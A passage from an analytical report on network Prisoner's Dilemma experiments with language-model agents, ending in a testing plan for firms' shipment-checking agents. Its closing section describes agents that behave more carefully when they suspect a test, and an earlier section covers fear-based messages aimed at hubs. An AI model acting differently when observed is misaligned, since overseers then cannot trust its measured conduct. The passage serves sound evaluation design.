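Counting individual choices would give higher figures. The average payoffs for seed 42 imply that agents cooperated in about 67% of their choices on the regular graph and 61% on the scale-free graph.

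#### Hubs influence the outcome

In the last two rows, Qiu gave the five agents with the most links (the hubs) the same personality, either cooperative or selfish. The cooperative type was sociable and valued harmony, and the selfish type was a commander who valued success and efficiency. Cooperative hubs raised cooperation and selfish hubs lowered it for all three seeds. The same happened with 100 and 300 agents, although selfish hubs lowered cooperation less in the largest network.

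Part of this effect arises because the hubs have so many links. In a scale-free network of this kind, the five best-connected of 50 agents typically take part in 40–50% of all links. The fall from 43.8% to 28.0% could therefore come entirely from the hubs' links, with no change in behaviour on the others. The rise to 67.5% is harder to explain this way, because both agents would have to cooperate on more than 90% of the hubs' links. Some of that gain probably spread to other links.

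Qiu didn't give the same personalities to five ordinary agents, a test that would have shown how much the result depends on position. Neighbours could also read a hub's personality type before deciding how to treat it. In two-player games, agents with no personality of their own cooperated more with partners whose label suggested kindness, but a business agent wouldn't normally carry such a label.

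#### A scale-free network doesn't necessarily favour cooperation

With Llama, the scale-free network had less cooperation than the regular graph for every seed, and also with 100 agents (46.5% against 55.3%) and 300 agents (47.0% against 55.0%). With Gemma 3 4B, the scale-free network had more cooperation (18.2% against 14.3%). A small version of Qwen2.5 cooperated on 6.3% of links on both graphs. The choice of model therefore affected cooperation far more than the choice of graph did, and it also changed which graph had more cooperation.

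The measured clustering doesn't support Qiu's explanation that the regular graph succeeded because its tightly clustered neighbourhoods protect cooperators. Clustering was only 0.09 on the regular graph, the lowest of the four networks tested, and 0.34 on a small-world network that had slightly less cooperation.

The graph seems to have affected cooperation mainly through the information about neighbours in the prompt. When Qiu removed the share of neighbours that had cooperated, cooperation dropped from 47.8% to 24.2% on the regular graph and from 42.0% to 23.4% on the scale-free one. All four networks then had nearly the same cooperation rate.

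Removing the record of earlier rounds with a partner made almost no difference in Qiu's two-player games, where 49.0% of choices were cooperative with the record and 49.3% without it. Qiu didn't try this on a network, so we don't know whether such records matter there. The personality prompts were responsible for most of the cooperation, since only 7.4% of choices in two-player games were cooperative without any personalities.

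### When agents see more of one another

Information about others can also reduce cooperation. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B play together for 20 rounds and varied only whose past actions each agent could see. In one of the six games, each agent could put up to 20 units into a shared pool. Each unit contributed returned half a unit to every one of the ten agents, so contributing raised the group's total payoff but lowered the contributor's own.

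The group did best in this game when agents couldn't see each other's individual contributions. Adding observation links mainly spread low contributions. In Qiu's experiment, many agents had cooperative personalities, so information about neighbours may have spread cooperation there. Both results make sense if agents tend to copy what they see others do, but the models and games differed too much to be sure.

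Ilami and Heydari then compared four observation networks with 40 links each. The network of two communities joined by a bridge did worst in all three games where self-interest could harm the group, with a total payoff 13–33% lower than the best network's. The network with hubs tended to do best, though this pattern was less clear.

This resembles a test of the replacement graph, because it concerns who can influence whom. But agents saw only actions, never earnings, so they couldn't pick out successful neighbours to copy. All ten agents also played with one another throughout, so cooperators in a community couldn't protect themselves by playing mostly with each other, as they can when the interaction graph also has communities. The result is a reason for caution about letting agents watch each other within closed groups, but it is little help in deciding who should trade with whom.

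*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) examined how the average number of steps between agents in a network affected their earnings in a search task, which is quite different from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Longer paths had no significant effect on the default language-model agents over 480 games, but clearly lowered earnings for a modified version of them. The estimate for the default agents was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size, so it isn't evidence that network shape doesn't matter to them.

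#### A scale-free study without language-model players

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, report high cooperation among 80 agents on a scale-free network, but the agents in that study aren't language models. A formula sets each agent's chance of cooperating from its general disposition and its exposure to persuasive messages. It contains no payoffs and no neighbour's action, and it gives an average agent a chance of about 65% before any message arrives.

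Llama 3.3 70B only proposed ways of influencing the population, and a selection program chose among these and other candidates. When the program's only goal was to maximise cooperation, it sent fear-based messages to hubs all ten times, and 87.3% of agents ended up cooperating. Rules that excluded such messages and limited exposure reduced this to 77.0%. The study tested only scale-free networks, so it is not evidence that this structure sustains cooperation. It does illustrate that a high cooperation rate can come from pressure on the agents, which an analyst looking only at the rate would miss.

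### How old the evidence is

These experiments used Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024, and Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. Leading public models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are one and a half to just over two years newer and far more capable. Nobody seems to have published a fixed-network test of the Prisoner's Dilemma with models of that generation.

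*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between companies and between generations of models, so it would be risky to assume that stronger models will cooperate more. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025), 225 agents chose where to live, and a move that suited one agent could make the whole population worse off. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves first by default but became more altruistic when agents shared a message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the common good from the start.

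Mechanisms other than network structure can also strongly affect cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) tested several mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, including contracts, in mixed groups of language models. Under these mechanisms, 90–100% of outcomes were cooperative when better-performing agents became more common.

### Running the test

The forty firms therefore have to test their own agents. A useful test would go as follows:

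1. Copy each agent as deployed, with its model, instructions, memory and tools, and give it realistic shipments to check.
2. Run the agents on the actual graph.
3. Run them on versions with shuffled links, in which every agent keeps the same number of partners.
4. Run them with new partners every round, again with the same number of partners each.
5. Repeat every condition, then change the mix of models, the hubs' settings, the wording and the payoffs one at a time.
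6. Between blocks of rounds, let owners change settings in the way they would in practice.

The second and third steps show whether it matters which agents are linked. A regular graph with the same number of links, 80, would show whether unequal degrees matter. Comparing the actual graph with the fourth step shows whether lasting partnerships matter. To find out why, the analyst can repeat both of these conditions with and without records of individual partners. If the advantage of lasting partners disappears without the records, reciprocity was probably responsible.

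Step six matters because the theory is mostly about strategies that spread from one agent to another. None of the experiments with fixed links described above included such spread. If owners copy from a leaderboard, the test should let them, even if this removes the graph's advantage.

#### Keep the information the same

An experiment that changes agents' partners can easily also change what the agents know. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a fixed opponent with shuffled ones over 100 rounds. In the shuffled condition, the prompt announced that opponents would change and gave no history with any particular opponent. This design is natural for a study of human behaviour, but a difference between the conditions could come from the announcement, the missing history or the changing partners.

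For the firms, the analyst should give agents in every condition records of the same length and form. In the condition with new partners, an agent could see what its current partner did with others in earlier rounds. The analyst should also run one version without the announcement.

#### Compare matched runs

Differences between runs can hide a real effect of the graph. In Qiu's results, cooperation on the regular graph varied by 17 points between seeds, but was on average only 7.5 points higher than on the scale-free graph. This gap varied much less, from 5.8 to 10.1 points, probably because both graphs had similar mixes of personalities for each seed.

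If the firms' agents varied to the same degree, detecting a five-point difference four times out of five would take about 37 separate runs on each graph. If the analyst put the same agents in matching positions on both graphs and compared the pairs, about five pairs might be enough. These numbers are very rough because they are based on only three seeds, so a small pilot should come first.

Twenty rounds would probably be too few. In the earlier example of two hubs, the defecting hub took about 36 rounds to switch to cooperation even after all its leaves had defected. On Qiu's regular graph, cooperation averaged 47.8% over 20 rounds and 52.1% over 100, so it was still changing after round 20.

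#### Mix the models

A test with only one model can overstate or understate how much that model cooperates in a mixed group. In the rewiring experiment by Fardnia and colleagues, Gemma 3 cooperated in 19% of its choices on the small-world network when every agent was Gemma 3, but in 44% when other models were present.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found the opposite effect. Two large models playing each other could cooperate for all 50 rounds, but each of the three larger models they tested stopped cooperating when its partner was Llama 3 8B, which nearly always defected. If one carrier's agent behaves like that, each of its partners may become careless. Any partner that treats all agents alike would then be careless with the others too. The analyst should use the deployment's real proportions of models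 and put each model in the hub positions in turn.

To test the hubs' influence, the analyst can give them careful settings in one set of runs and careless settings in another. The analyst should then repeat the test on an equal number of ordinary agents, and again on enough ordinary agents to affect as many links as the hubs do. Counting cooperation only on links between unchanged agents shows whether the changed agents' behaviour has spread.

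#### Vary the payoffs

The exact formula predicts that cooperation among forty agents with four partners each needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above 4.75 under death-birth updating. The analyst could therefore test ratios of 3 and 6. If the theory holds, cooperation should do better with fixed partners than with changing ones at 6 but not at 3. If fixed partners help cooperation equally at both ratios, reciprocity is a more likely explanation.

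Some existing payoffs are poor choices for this test. In the "harsh" game from the study of cooperation across companies and generations, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 7, the cooperator gets 0, and two cooperators get 3 each. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, so a low cooperation rate could reflect sensible turn-taking.

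### How errors show themselves

Most errors leave signs that an analyst can look for in the logs or in one additional run:

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Agents respond to the names of the actions | Cooperation changes when the names change but the payoffs don't |
| Agents misunderstand the payoffs | They keep paying for checks that help nobody, or stay careless when care pays better whatever partners do |
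| An instruction produces the cooperation | It is similar on every graph and collapses without the instruction |
| Failed replies count as cooperation | Cooperation is highest where the error log is longest |
| Agents share a channel outside the graph | Agents with no link between them change together |
| The run is too short | Cooperation is still rising or falling at the end |
| The average hides two possible endings | Single runs end near full cooperation or full defection |
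| Agents have no lasting strategies | They repeat their actions no more often than weighted coins would |

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' program recorded cooperation whenever an agent failed ten times to give a usable answer. This never happened with Llama 4, but formatting errors were most common in the first round, so with a less reliable model the same rule could make agents falsely appear to start out cooperative.

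#### Agents that recognise the game

A language model's training data includes a great deal of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the model may repeat that text instead of responding to its own situation. This is sometimes visible, as in an example from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), where the prompt described a shared pot of money without naming the game and a model still identified it as a "Public Goods Game" in its explanation.

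Recognition can also depend on single words. Llama 3 70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos called the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect" and asked for an immediate answer. Removing the game's name or changing the size of the payoffs didn't change this, but the models stopped cooperating unconditionally when the actions had neutral names. Asking Llama 3 70B to reason step by step made it defect almost every time, even with the original names.

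Such a habit would produce just as much cooperation if the agents had new partners every round, so the comparison in step four would distinguish it from an effect of the graph. Without that comparison, an analyst could easily confuse the two.

Even with neutral names, a model can recognize what kind of problem it faces from a bare table of payoffs. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), most models defected in 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to realistic stories, 14 models chose the self-interested action 7.7 percentage points more often on average across the Prisoner's Dilemma and a related game. If the firms' agents normally see a request to check a shipment, a test with a payoff table would probably underestimate how careful they are.

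The analyst should therefore write several versions of the same task and check whether the graphs rank in the same order in each. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) applies this kind of check to the Prisoner's Dilemma by comparing a standard description with moral and risk-based ones and by changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds. Han and colleagues also warn that a cooperation rate from a single payoff matrix may not be a stable property of the model.

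Large differences between models can persist when the prompt is reworded. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94% of its money whether the prompt described a formal game or a community project. The share of free riders with o1-mini fell from 69.3% to 45.7% in the community version, but o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama. A new description may therefore affect how much careful checking a firm gets, even if the ranking of models stays the same.

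#### Agents that recognise the test

Agents may also be more careful because they suspect they are being tested. The analyst can search their written reasoning for remarks about tests, but finding none does little to rule out that suspicion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare in its tests, but notes that models may be aware of a test without mentioning it. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the model sometimes behaved worse.

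The clearest sign is that agents behave differently in the test than in ordinary work. If they check 90% of test shipments properly but only 60% of comparable real ones, the test has overestimated their care. To measure this, firms can agree to slip a few shipments with known faults into normal traffic, with the usual message format, delays and workload. Partners' agents should be unable to tell these shipments from real ones, and someone has to make sure that none leads to a real delivery.
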